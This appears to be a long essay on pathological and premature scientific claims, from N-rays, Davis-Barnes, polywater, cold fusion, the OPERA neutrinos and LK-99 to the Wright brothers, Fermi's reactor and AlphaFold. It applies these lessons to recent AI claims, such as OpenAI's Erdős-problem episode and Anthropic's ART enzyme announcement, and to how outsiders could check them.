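Langmuir investigated this case himself. On 23 April 1929 Bergen Davis, a professor at Columbia University, visited General Electric's laboratory to describe an experiment he had done with Barnes, a colleague. They sent alpha particles, which are helium nuclei with two positive charges, down a tube alongside a stream of electrons. Electrons accelerated by 590 volts moved at the same speed as the alpha particles and might combine with them. An alpha particle that picked up an electron would have half its original charge, so a magnet would bend its path less and it would land elsewhere. Barnes sat in a dark room and used a microscope to count the tiny flashes that alpha particles made on a screen.

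Davis and Barnes reported that about 80% of the alpha particles captured an electron at 590 volts, and that the same happened at ten or twelve other voltages, which matched the energy levels in Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. They said the effect vanished if the voltage was off by a hundredth of a volt. They expected to measure a basic constant of atomic physics more accurately than anyone had before, although physicists already knew it to about one part in a hundred million.

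In *Davis-Barnes Effect*, a transcript of this part of the lecture, Langmuir recalls someone asking how the capture rate depended on the density of the electron current. It didn't depend on it, and Davis said they could even let the filament that supplied the electrons cool to room temperature. Langmuir objected that there would then be almost no electrons to capture. Davis replied that electrons were now known to be waves, so they didn't have to be there.

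About two days later Langmuir went to New York with C. W. Hewlett, a colleague who built Geiger counters. They sat in the dark for half an hour and then counted flashes. Langmuir got 50 or 60, Hewlett got 70, and Barnes got 230. Langmuir timed Barnes's two-minute counts with a stopwatch and found that they lasted from 70 to 115 seconds.

An assistant named Hull set the voltage on a dial that ran from one to a thousand volts, which he read to the nearest hundredth. At 325.01 volts Barnes counted 52, which disappointed him, and at 325.02 he counted 48. He then tried 325.015, counted 107, and decided this was the peak. Langmuir whispered to Hull to move the voltage by a tenth of a volt, which should have wiped out the effect, but Barnes, who didn't know about the change, counted 96.

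Langmuir then wrote a sequence of voltage-on and voltage-off trials on a card for Hull to follow. Barnes's counts matched the card, which looked like a successful blind test. But Langmuir noticed that when the voltage was off, Hull had nothing to adjust and sat back in his chair, and that Barnes could just about see him. So he told Hull to switch between 325 and 320 volts instead, and to adjust the dial just as carefully at both. Barnes took twelve more readings and got about half of them right. If he got exactly six right, and a real effect would have let him get 95% right, the likelihood ratio is about 21,000 to 1 in favour of guessing.

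Barnes immediately explained that gas had got into the tube and that the electrodes must have warped. Davis was dumbfounded, because he remembered finding the peaks before anyone had compared them with Bohr's theory. He presented the work to the National Academy of Sciences anyway, and Barnes published it in 1930. Langmuir had written Davis a 22-page letter and sent a copy to Bohr, so that Bohr could pass it on to anyone planning to repeat the experiment. One physicist in England who hadn't heard about the letter tried the experiment and couldn't confirm the effect. In 1931 Davis and Barnes reported that they couldn't reproduce it either, and that the power of suggestion might have influenced the counts.

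The affair had lasted about two years, and Langmuir mentions no other laboratory that reproduced the effect. It did attract theorists, including Arnold Sommerfeld, one of the leading physicists in Germany, who proposed an explanation of how the capture might happen. His explanation gave no reason to think that Barnes had counted correctly, though a clever explanation of a result can easily look like support for it.

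### Polywater

In 1961 Nikolai Fedyakin, a physicist in the Russian city of Kostroma, found that water condensed in very narrow quartz tubes was about as thick as syrup. Boris Derjaguin, who directed a surface physics laboratory in Moscow, took over the work and reported that the liquid froze at −40°C or below and boiled at 150°C or above. Western scientists took no notice until he presented the findings at a meeting in Nottingham in 1966.

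By 1968 Americans were studying it too. The spectroscopist Ellis Lippincott named it "polywater", on the theory that the water molecules had linked up into a polymer. The renowned British physicist J. D. Bernal called it the most important physical-chemical discovery of the century. In 1969 journalists took up the story and wrote of a "polywater gap" with the Soviet Union, like the supposed bomber and missile gaps. The Pentagon picked a company to study the substance.

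Some laboratories could make polywater and others couldn't. The main worry was contamination, and the papers described extensive efforts to rule it out. Then in 1970 Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto of Bell Labs analysed some samples and found mostly sodium and chlorine. Rousseau also tested his own sweat after a game of handball, and its infrared spectrum closely resembled that of polywater. When researchers repeated the original experiments with thoroughly cleaned glassware, the strange properties disappeared. Derjaguin had believed in polywater for about a decade, but unlike Blondlot he changed his mind, and in August 1973 he and a colleague wrote in Nature that impurities were responsible.

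Bauer defends the polywater researchers. He says that the impurities were below the level that instruments of the time could detect, which seems too generous, since Rousseau and Porto found impurities in 1970. He also makes the fair point that the Russians had chosen quartz because glass was known to contaminate water.

Bauer also rejects a well-known argument that chemists should have dismissed polywater from the start. The physicist Richard Feynman remarked that if polywater existed, there would be an animal that drank ordinary water, excreted polywater and lived on the energy difference. Bauer answers that a substance doesn't turn into a more stable one without a feasible way to do so. He uses diamond and graphite as his example but gets them the wrong way round, since graphite is the more stable form under ordinary conditions. His point still holds, because the diamonds in people's rings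 don't turn into graphite. Theory alone didn't rule polywater out, so someone had to test it with clean glassware.

### What went wrong

The N-ray and Davis-Barnes experiments both relied on a person in a dark room as the measuring instrument, and that person knew what the result should be. When Wood and Langmuir visited and changed something without telling the observer, the effects disappeared. To do this they needed access to the laboratory, but not a better theory of radiation or more sensitive equipment.

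Polywater is an exception to this pattern. The liquid was real and ordinary instruments recorded its odd properties, so a blind observer would have got the same readings as everyone else. Scientists were wrong about what the liquid was made of.

Expectation played a part in all three cases. Physicists had found X-rays in 1895, radioactivity in 1896 and the electron in 1897, so it was reasonable to look for another kind of ray in 1903. Davis and Barnes knew from Bohr's theory where the peaks should be, and they looked near the predicted values until they found something. Davis admitted that they hadn't searched the whole range of voltages, which would have taken far too long.

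National pride probably made the N-ray mistake worse. A German had discovered X-rays, N-rays gave France a discovery of its own, and most of the confirmations came from French laboratories. In the polywater affair, rivalry seems to have spread the mistake across borders. American and Soviet scientists had every reason to look for each other's errors, but many of the Americans copied the Soviet method and got the same contamination, so their confirmation didn't rule contamination out.

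### Do the symptoms work?

Langmuir chose cases he already knew were false. This is a serious weakness, because he never counted how often true discoveries show the same symptoms.

Bauer finds Langmuir's symptoms of pathological science in sound science too. They fit prions, the infectious proteins whose discovery won Stanley Prusiner a Nobel Prize. Particle physicists look for faint effects in vast numbers of measurements, atomic clocks are said to be accurate to ten or more decimal places, and the theory of black holes is fantastic. The rise and fall of support is not a reliable guide either. Bauer suspects that many sound fields, such as high-temperature superconductors, boom and then shrink, while belief in parapsychology shows no sign of dying out. He thinks people apply the label "pathological science" afterwards to bold ideas that failed.

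Scientists have also disagreed about where to apply the label. Robert Hall, who transcribed the lecture, added an epilogue with further examples, and *‘Pathological Science’* (Faust, Michel and colleagues, 1990) is a set of letters disputing it. The additions to the 1985 edition included the detection of gravitational waves. The early detections were probably mistakes, even though the waves exist and physicists detected them in 2015 with much better instruments.

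Quantum mechanics is another awkward case. The Genetic Literacy Project's article describes how it might have looked to Isaac Newton, with its fantastic theory, great accuracy and effects near the limits of detection. The article answers that quantum mechanics kept gaining supporters, that its defenders gave considered replies to objections, and that experiments confirmed its predictions. The growth in support doesn't help anyone judge a new claim, because it becomes visible only later. The other two are more useful because people could check them at the time.

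Bauer's criticism shows that counting symptoms is not a sound way to diagnose a false discovery, but individual symptoms can still be useful. A claim of great accuracy, for example, can be tested, though it isn't suspicious in itself. Physicists can check one atomic clock against another, whereas Barnes's claim to measure to hundredths of a volt failed as soon as Hull moved the dial by a tenth of a volt.

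The same goes for stubbornness. Bauer cites the biologists François Jacob and Sydney Brenner, who repeated an experiment over and over because they were sure of their hypothesis, and who helped discover messenger RNA. He is right that Blondlot's persistence would look admirable if N-rays were real. But repeating an experiment until it works is different from explaining away a failed test that one had agreed to.

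Bauer also suggests that if anyone in the N-ray affair behaved unethically, it was Wood, who secretly tampered with the equipment. That seems harsh, because Wood had to test whether the observers' knowledge of the setup affected what they reported. But the sealed screens he proposed would have tested this with everyone's consent.

### Claims about AI

Faintness was the clearest symptom in the N-ray case, and it is largely absent from what current AI models can do. Millions of people use these models every day, and they can see that a program runs without the dark room that observing N-rays required. Anyone can verify the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by doing the arithmetic. Hugging Face confirmed the break-in it suffered, though it had no reason to want one. People at the AI laboratories are therefore very unlikely to be imagining their models' abilities as Blondlot imagined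 his rays.

Polywater is a closer comparison, because insiders could be describing a real effect and still be wrong about its cause. A model might do well on an exam because the questions were in its training data. In a claim of recursive self-improvement, the most likely counterpart to polywater's impurities is human work. If researchers chose the problem, discarded the bad attempts and repaired the good one, the result may be excellent but still be weak evidence of what the AI could have done without them. Using new questions and recording what people contributed would help guard against these errors.

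Ad hoc excuses are easy to make for AI too. Someone who finds a model disappointing may well be told that they used the wrong version or gave it poor instructions. This resembles Blondlot's complaint about insensitive eyes, but for AI it is often true. Greg Brockman's engineer failed with one version of a model and succeeded with the next. Wood's response works whether or not the excuse is true. He accepted that his own eyes might be the problem and let the believers do the looking. An outsider could likewise choose the tasks and let the laboratory's best users run the model however they liked. If those users fail and offer a new excuse, it deserves much less patience.

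Unblinded observation is probably the most important of the problems that carry over, although it isn't on Langmuir's list of six. Brockman's engineer knew which version was new. It is hard to imagine that a finished program runs when it doesn't, but a feeling that one model is much smarter than another, or that a team is moving faster, is much more like counting flashes. A laboratory could ask its staff to judge pieces of work without knowing which model or person had produced them. It would also have to watch for giveaways like Hull's chair, such as a model's recognisable writing style.

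Langmuir's symptom of an effect that doesn't depend on the strength of its cause suggests another check. If AI is speeding up research, teams that use it more, or use a better model, should generally speed up more. This comparison could mislead, because the best teams may adopt new tools first. But a speed-up that stayed the same however much AI people used would be suspicious, as Davis's constant 80% was.

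The remaining symptoms are less useful. Few announcements of AGI are precise enough to claim great accuracy, and Brockman's "70 to 80% there" has no defined scale. Whether recursive self-improvement sounds fantastic depends mostly on what the listener already believed. The pattern of rising and then falling support is no help until the argument is over.

The effect is again faint, however, when the claim is about the pace of research. Progress at a laboratory also depends on computing power, new staff and luck, so AI's contribution could be real but hard to distinguish from theirs. The OpenAI staff who felt that progress was faster knew they were using the new tools, and presumably hoped the tools worked.

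## What happens when a discovery is announced before others can check it?

Robert Wood and Irving Langmuir could explain the N-rays and the Davis-Barnes effect because the experimenters let them into their laboratories. Most people who hear about a discovery have only what the discoverers release. A premature claim is one that someone announces before the evidence can support it or before others can test it, and it may still turn out to be true. Three famous claims from physics turned out to be false, but scientists settled one in about four weeks and are still arguing about another.

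### Cold fusion

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the Sun. It normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton announced at a press conference that they had achieved it on a tabletop.

Fleischmann and Pons had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. One electrode in each cell was palladium, a metal that soaks up hydrogen, and they thought the deuterium nuclei inside it came close enough to fuse. Most of the time a cell gave out as much power as it took in. But in some runs the temperature jumped from about 30°C to about 50°C and stayed there for two days or more, although nobody had changed the input. They calculated that no chemical reaction could produce so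 much heat.

Nuclear physicists objected that Fleischmann and Pons had detected far too few neutrons for the heat to come from ordinary fusion between deuterium nuclei. About half of such fusions release a neutron, so every watt of heat should have come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second. That would kill someone standing next to the cell within about an hour, yet both men were in good health.

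Rivalry explains much of the hurry. In 1988 Fleischmann and Pons applied for money from the US Department of Energy. One of the reviewers was Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University who was doing similar work. The two teams seem to have agreed to send their papers to Nature together on 24 March 1989. But the University of Utah wanted to establish priority and thought the patents could be very valuable, so Fleischmann and Pons went to the press a day early. Jones was upset and faxed his own paper to Nature. At the press conference, Fleischmann and Pons said that they had confirmed the result dozens of times and had no doubts.

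They had not published their protocol, so other laboratories had to work from the few details available. On 10 April a group at Texas A&M University reported excess heat, and later that day a group at Georgia Tech reported neutrons. Georgia Tech withdrew its result three days later, after finding that heat caused false readings in its neutron detectors. Nathan Lewis's team at Caltech tried many variations of the experiment and found nothing. On 1 May, at a meeting of the American Physical Society, eight of the nine leading speakers said they considered the claim dead. In November a Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source and opposed a special research programme, but it supported modest funding for focused experiments.

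So most physicists had made up their minds in under six weeks, despite the missing details. Supporters held out because the heat appeared irregularly, and often only after the palladium had been absorbing deuterium for weeks. A laboratory that saw no heat could therefore never quite prove it had done the experiment properly.

Secrecy made this worse. The state of Utah spent $4.5 million on a National Cold Fusion Institute, which in September 1990 listed 92 groups in ten countries that had reported excess heat. That number means little unless we know how many groups had tried. The institute refused to release its own evidence because doing so might endanger its patents. When a physicist at Pons's university published negative results, a lawyer for Pons and Fleischmann threatened to sue, though he later apologised.

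The Department of Energy reviewed the evidence again in 2004. Its reviewers split about evenly on whether the cells had produced extra heat, though most said the effect wasn't repeatable and hadn't grown in more than a decade of work. Google then paid for teams at MIT, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and elsewhere to develop rigorous protocols over several years, and in 2019 the teams reported in Nature that they had found no cold fusion. US Navy scientists still announced another coordinated study in 2021.

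### The neutrinos that arrived early

Neutrinos are particles with almost no mass that pass easily through rock. From 2008 the European laboratory CERN, near Geneva, sent a beam of them through the Earth to OPERA, a detector about 730 kilometres away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 thousandths of a second. In September 2011, after detecting about 16,000 neutrinos over three years, the OPERA team reported that they arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would.

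According to Einstein's theory of relativity, nothing can travel faster than light. Astronomers also had a more direct reason to doubt OPERA's result. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached Earth roughly three hours before its light, as theory predicts, because the light takes longer to escape the star. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years early. This didn't refute the result outright, because the star's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's.

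The team estimated the uncertainty of its measurement at about 10 nanoseconds, which put the odds against a statistical fluke at hundreds of millions to one. That estimate covered only the errors the team had thought of, and an error it had overlooked was always a more likely explanation than a fluke.

OPERA's physicists had spent months looking for a mistake. When they couldn't find one, they posted a paper describing their method, presented it at an open seminar at CERN and asked other physicists to scrutinise it. They deliberately offered no theory of what the result might mean. Some members of the team still thought it was too early to announce the result and kept their names off the paper.

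One early suspicion concerned the beam, because CERN was sending out particles in long pulses and nobody knew exactly when any one neutrino had set off. That autumn CERN switched to much shorter pulses, and OPERA again found neutrinos arriving about 60 nanoseconds early. This removed the worry about pulse length, but the repeat used the same clock as the original.

Early in 2012 the team traced the error to a loose connector on the fibre-optic cable that carried the time from a GPS receiver to the detector's main clock. Less light got through, so the electronics took longer to register each timing signal. As a result, the clock ran about 73 nanoseconds behind and recorded neutrinos as arriving sooner than they had. A smaller fault elsewhere in the timing system had partly offset the error.

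In March 2012 ICARUS, a neighbouring detector with its own timing equipment, measured the same beam and found neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. By June the results from all four experiments at Gran Sasso agreed, and CERN announced that faulty equipment had caused the original result. The episode lasted less than nine months, but it led OPERA's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, to resign in March, after many of their colleagues voted no confidence in them.

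### LK-99

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance. Known superconductors need intense cold or enormous pressure, so one that worked in an ordinary room would be extremely valuable. In July 2023 a South Korean team led by Lee Sukbae and Kim Ji-Hoon posted preprints, papers that no journal has yet reviewed, saying that they had made one. The material was a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They called it LK-99, after Lee, Kim and 1999, the year they began studying it.

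This announcement was much less cautious than OPERA's. One of the preprints called the work "a brand-new historical event that opens a new era for humankind". There were also signs of a quarrel over credit. Two papers with different author lists appeared within hours of each other, and Lee told Korean journalists that a former colleague had posted the first without permission.

But the preprints included a recipe. It needed a furnace, a few days and fairly common ingredients, so laboratories and amateurs around the world tried it, some of them sharing their attempts on social media. They looked for the two effects the Korean team had reported: a sharp drop in electrical resistance at about 105°C and flakes that partly floated above a magnet.

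Some of them did see a drop or a floating flake, and for a week or two this looked like confirmation. Then Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the temperature at which the resistance dropped. The recipe also produces copper sulphide as an impurity, which changes structure at about 104°C, lowering its resistance. Physicists in Beijing measured copper sulphide and found the same kind of sudden drop. A group at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart grew LK-99 crystals without using sulphur, and they were insulators. Ordinary magnetism could explain the floating. By the middle of August, about four weeks after the preprints, most specialists considered the question closed.

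The LK-99 episode resembles the polywater episode, except that the latter lasted for years. In both cases, and at OPERA, repeating the original procedure reproduced the mistake. The people who found the cause did so by changing the part of the procedure responsible for it.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, posted that the company's GPT-5 model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and had made significant partial progress on eleven others.

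eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes what happened next. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder. Bloom called it "a dramatic misrepresentation". As Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him, "open" on his site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post, and within days the claim was dead.

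The error came entirely from changing "listed as open" to "previously unsolved". Sellke's wording was accurate, though easy to misread. Weil's colleagues who repeated the claim added no evidence, since they were apparently relying on the same post.

Some of the criticism also went too far. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But in the search that started the episode, GPT-5's response to the user mentioned an existing reference. People at OpenAI, not the model, described this as a new solution.

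Finding lost solutions is also useful. On Bloom's site, 111 problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. In the months after Weil's post, AI tools helped move about a hundred more to solved. Most of that was again literature search, but in many cases the models combined known theorems into a solution. AI has since solved major open problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, so the error of October 2025 did not show that language models would always be limited to looking things up.

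### Claude and the enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in biology. About 950 copies of its Claude model, working as agents, had spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on the 20 most interesting.

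One of these became ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases, which occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a known reverse transcriptase, an adjacent partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats look somewhat like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. In Anthropic's experiments with an infecting virus, the repeats gave rise to distinct short RNA molecules, so they probably do something, but nobody knows what. According to its technical report, Anthropic had not shown that the enzyme was active, and in late October it still described the system's function as unknown.

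Many biologists thought that "discovery" was too strong a word. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a viral post, endorsed by the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. A Japanese team noticed CRISPR's strange repeats in 1987, but biologists didn't demonstrate its role in bacterial immunity until 2007 or turn it into a gene-editing tool until 2012. An unexplained pattern can lead to a major advance, but only after a lot of work by other people, and most odd patterns presumably lead to nothing comparable. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR gene editing, called ART "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation, which seems about right.

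The argument about credit was more heated. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who does computational biology at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already spent four years on these enzymes without publishing anything. They had also shared unpublished material with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". He worried at first that Anthropic had used his conversations to train later models. He doesn't accuse the company of deliberate copying, and he says he can't demonstrate that it took his work. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

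Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which reports this statement, found no evidence that settles the matter.

The two sides contradict each other less than the headlines implied. Anthropic was talking about published work and Mestre's was unpublished, so both can be right if two groups found the same pattern independently. That happens often in science, especially when both groups search public DNA databases.

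*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports that Mestre says he described the system in 2022. But according to the New York Times, he first encountered the enzymes that year, and he said his team had known about the repeats for "more than one year". The repeats matter more here because Anthropic agrees that the enzyme was already known. If Mestre's account is right, his team was still ahead by a year or so.

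Anthropic has described the human guidance in several ways. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found it "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report, which is the most precise, describes a first phase in which the agents searched without human intervention and delivered written reports, and a second in which the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

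If that is accurate, the agents picked out the pattern themselves, and people guided much of what came after. It is still unclear how much expertise went into the initial prompt. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that such systems are very good at grunt work "when orchestrated by experts in the field", and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. A good prompt from such people could narrow the search a great deal, but their authorship doesn't show that this happened.

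### Three ways to be wrong

An announcement can be wrong because the effect doesn't exist. Palladium cells don't produce fusion, neutrinos don't travel faster than light and LK-99 isn't a superconductor, although each team had measured something. Researchers can catch this error by repeating the measurement with different equipment or a purer sample.

An effect can also be real but smaller than the announcement suggests. This may be true of ART. The pattern exists, but the comparison with CRISPR can lead people to imagine a new gene-editing tool that nobody has shown to exist. To correct this error, other biologists need to measure what the system does. Replication doesn't help much, because they would find the same repeats.

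The last possibility is that the result is sound but the wrong party gets the credit. The ten solutions credited to GPT-5 were real, but human mathematicians had produced them. To find this out, people need records such as earlier papers, dated drafts, prompts and logs of what the agents did.

If Mestre's team did find the same repeats independently, Anthropic's claim to be first is weaker, but its claim that the pattern exists is stronger because a second group has seen it. In that case, the dispute is a reason to be more confident that Claude did not imagine the pattern.

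How much misassigned credit matters depends on the claim. A patient who gets a new treatment doesn't care whether a person or a model thought of it. But a claim that AI now does research by itself is false if experts supplied the crucial idea, even if the resulting science is excellent. The same is true of a claim of recursive self-improvement.

### Why some errors lasted longer

How quickly the LK-99 and OPERA claims were corrected depended more on how easily others could check them than on how modestly they were announced. LK-99's discoverers proclaimed a new era for humankind and fell out over authorship, but the correction took only about four weeks because anyone with a furnace could follow the recipe. OPERA's team did almost everything right, yet the correction took nearly nine months because very few places in the world can detect a beam of neutrinos from CERN.

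Openness about the method seems to matter most. Bloom could correct Weil almost immediately because the list of problems, the meaning of "open" and the old papers were all public. With cold fusion, outsiders had to guess at the procedure, so supporters could always blame a failure on a wrong guess. Secrecy was not the only obstacle, though, because an effect that comes and goes would have been hard to rule out even with a complete protocol. The five cases are also not a fair sample of premature claims, since they all became famous.

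Stated doubt probably matters more for how the discoverers behave afterwards. OPERA's physicists had said publicly that they might be wrong, so they could keep looking for the fault, and they found the loose cable themselves. Fleischmann and Pons, whose university's patents depended on their claim, had said publicly that they had no doubts, and they never retracted the claim.

Inviting disproof also gives critics something specific to do. The suspicion about OPERA's long pulses was mistaken, but it led to a new measurement within weeks. This only works if critics can examine the part they suspect. Anyone with the right skills can look for ART's repeats in DNA data, so that part of Anthropic's claim is easy to check. Outsiders would find it much harder to settle the argument over credit, because it depends on Anthropic's training data, its full agent logs, and Mestre's unpublished drafts.

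## When were insiders right and outside doubters wrong?

Some people who made startling claims were right, though well-informed outsiders didn't believe them or never heard that anything had happened. Someone who had heard only of N-rays, polywater and cold fusion would expect the next startling announcement to be false too.

### The Wright brothers

On 17 December 1903, Orville and Wilbur Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, made four flights in a powered aeroplane near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest lasted 59 seconds, and five people watched. The brothers then moved to a field outside Dayton, where Wilbur flew about 24 miles in circles on 5 October 1905.

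The Wright brothers wanted few people to watch their flights. Scientific American reported in June 1904 that few people had seen a recent trial, which ended with broken propellers, and that "great secrecy was maintained". The Wrights were waiting for a patent, which they received in May 1906, and they wanted a government to sign a contract before they showed it the machine. After October 1905 they didn't fly again for two and a half years. They did write letters. A member of the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain read one to the society in December 1905, and it was published as *Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright* (1906). But an editor's note in *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* (Wright and Wright, 1908) describes their earlier accounts as "brief statements of bare accomplishments", with no explanation of how they had done it.

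On 13 January 1906, *Scientific American* mocked reports of the Wright brothers' flights in "The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances" (title as listed in Centennial of Flight's *Wright Brothers Bibliography*). The editors argued that if anyone had made such flights near an American city, enterprising reporters would have found out long ago.

This argument from silence depended on how likely reporters were to cover a real flight. If the chance was 95%, their silence should divide the odds that the flights were real by twenty, but if it was 50%, their silence should only halve those odds. The second figure is probably closer, because an editor at the Dayton Daily News later recalled that people kept coming to the office to report the flights and that the staff didn't believe them.

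In March 1906 the Wrights sent the Aero Club of America a statement that named 17 witnesses, and the magazine's editor sent the witnesses eleven questions. He also wrote to Octave Chanute, an engineer who knew the brothers well, to verify a statement Chanute had published in a German journal. On 7 April, Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) reported 160 flights averaging a mile each, and by December the magazine was calling the Wrights' machine "the First Successful Aeroplane".

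The editors changed their minds in about three months without seeing a flight. The Wrights had chosen the witnesses, which weakens the evidence a little. But seeing whether a man is in the air takes no expertise, and for the reports to be false, 17 people would have had to lie or make the same strange mistake.

Many Europeans doubted the Wrights for longer. On 8 August 1908 Wilbur took off from a racecourse near Le Mans in France, circled smoothly in front of a small crowd and landed after less than two minutes. French pilots had flown by then, but they couldn't control an aeroplane nearly as well. The public argument about the Wrights' claims ended almost at once.

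The doubters' initial skepticism was reasonable. Nine days before the Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk, a machine built by Samuel Langley, a well-known scientist with War Department funding, had crashed into the Potomac River on take-off. But the doubters were wrong to treat the brothers' secrecy, which had an obvious commercial reason, as a sign of fraud.

### A reactor under a sports ground

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in The Times and was annoyed. He soon thought of a way atoms might supply power. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could each strike another nucleus and release four. After 80 such doublings there would be about a trillion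 trillion neutrons.

Neither man had private data. Rutherford was right about the methods of the day, which used far more energy than they released. Szilard had the right mechanism but didn't know which element would work. He patented the idea, assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and tried several elements without success. In December 1938 he offered to give up the patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium.

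On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. The public learned of it only after the atomic bombings of August 1945. A decisive threshold had been crossed more than two and a half years before outsiders heard any claim about it that they could believe or doubt.

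Outsiders did have a hint of the atomic bomb project. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed in 1942 that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn of a secret weapons project. He was right about the project, but he couldn't tell from the missing papers how far it had got.

Experts also sometimes doubted claims that were true. Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in Germany's wartime uranium research, was a prisoner in England when he heard about Hiroshima, and at first he refused to believe that the bomb had anything to do with uranium. His own team had never got a reactor working, and he seems to have judged the Americans by that. An insider at one AI laboratory could easily make the same mistake about another laboratory's progress.

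Unlike AGI, Fermi's threshold had an exact definition. A reaction sustains itself when each generation of neutrons is at least as large as the one before, and the physicists could hear their counters speeding up. The reactor initially produced about half a watt, less than a torch bulb. Nuclear power stations didn't supply a public grid until the 1950s, more than a decade later.

### AlphaFold's blind test

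Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and for about fifty years biologists had tried to predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers send competitors only the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes without knowing which team made each one.

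In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a protein structure prediction contest, far ahead of every other team. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. They were surprised enough to wonder whether DeepMind had cheated, so one of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, supplied a protein whose structure could not have been leaked, because his own laboratory had tried for ten years to determine it and failed. AlphaFold's prediction let Lupas's team make sense of its old X-ray data in about half an hour.

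DeepMind made a very large claim about its own system, AlphaFold, and outsiders could believe it within months, before the company had released the code. AlphaFold's scores in CASP left little doubt about what it could do. Some biologists still disputed the wording of headlines that called the protein-folding problem "solved", and they had a point. CASP had tested whether AlphaFold could predict the shapes of mostly single proteins, but not whether anyone understood how proteins fold, move or bind to drugs.

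### The mathematics of 2026

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that. Specifically, he thought that for any exponent above 1, however close to 1, the number of pairs would stay below n raised to that exponent once n was large enough. OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this limit for infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that the exponent can be at least 1.014.

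One can describe Erdős's grid with the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. Each is a point in the plane, and adding a number of absolute value 1 to any point moves it exactly one unit. A system with many numbers of absolute value 1 can therefore produce many pairs of points one unit apart. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with an infinite sequence of number systems that contain far more such numbers. Number theorists already knew how to build these systems, but hardly anyone expected them to matter for a question about distances between points in the plane.

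Nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the argument, as The Decoder reported. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives their own complete version and states that "perhaps most experts" had believed the conjecture. One of the nine, Thomas Bloom, had exposed OpenAI's false claim about ten Erdős problems seven months earlier. OpenAI had solicited their paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, which would be a serious weakness if readers couldn't read the proof themselves.

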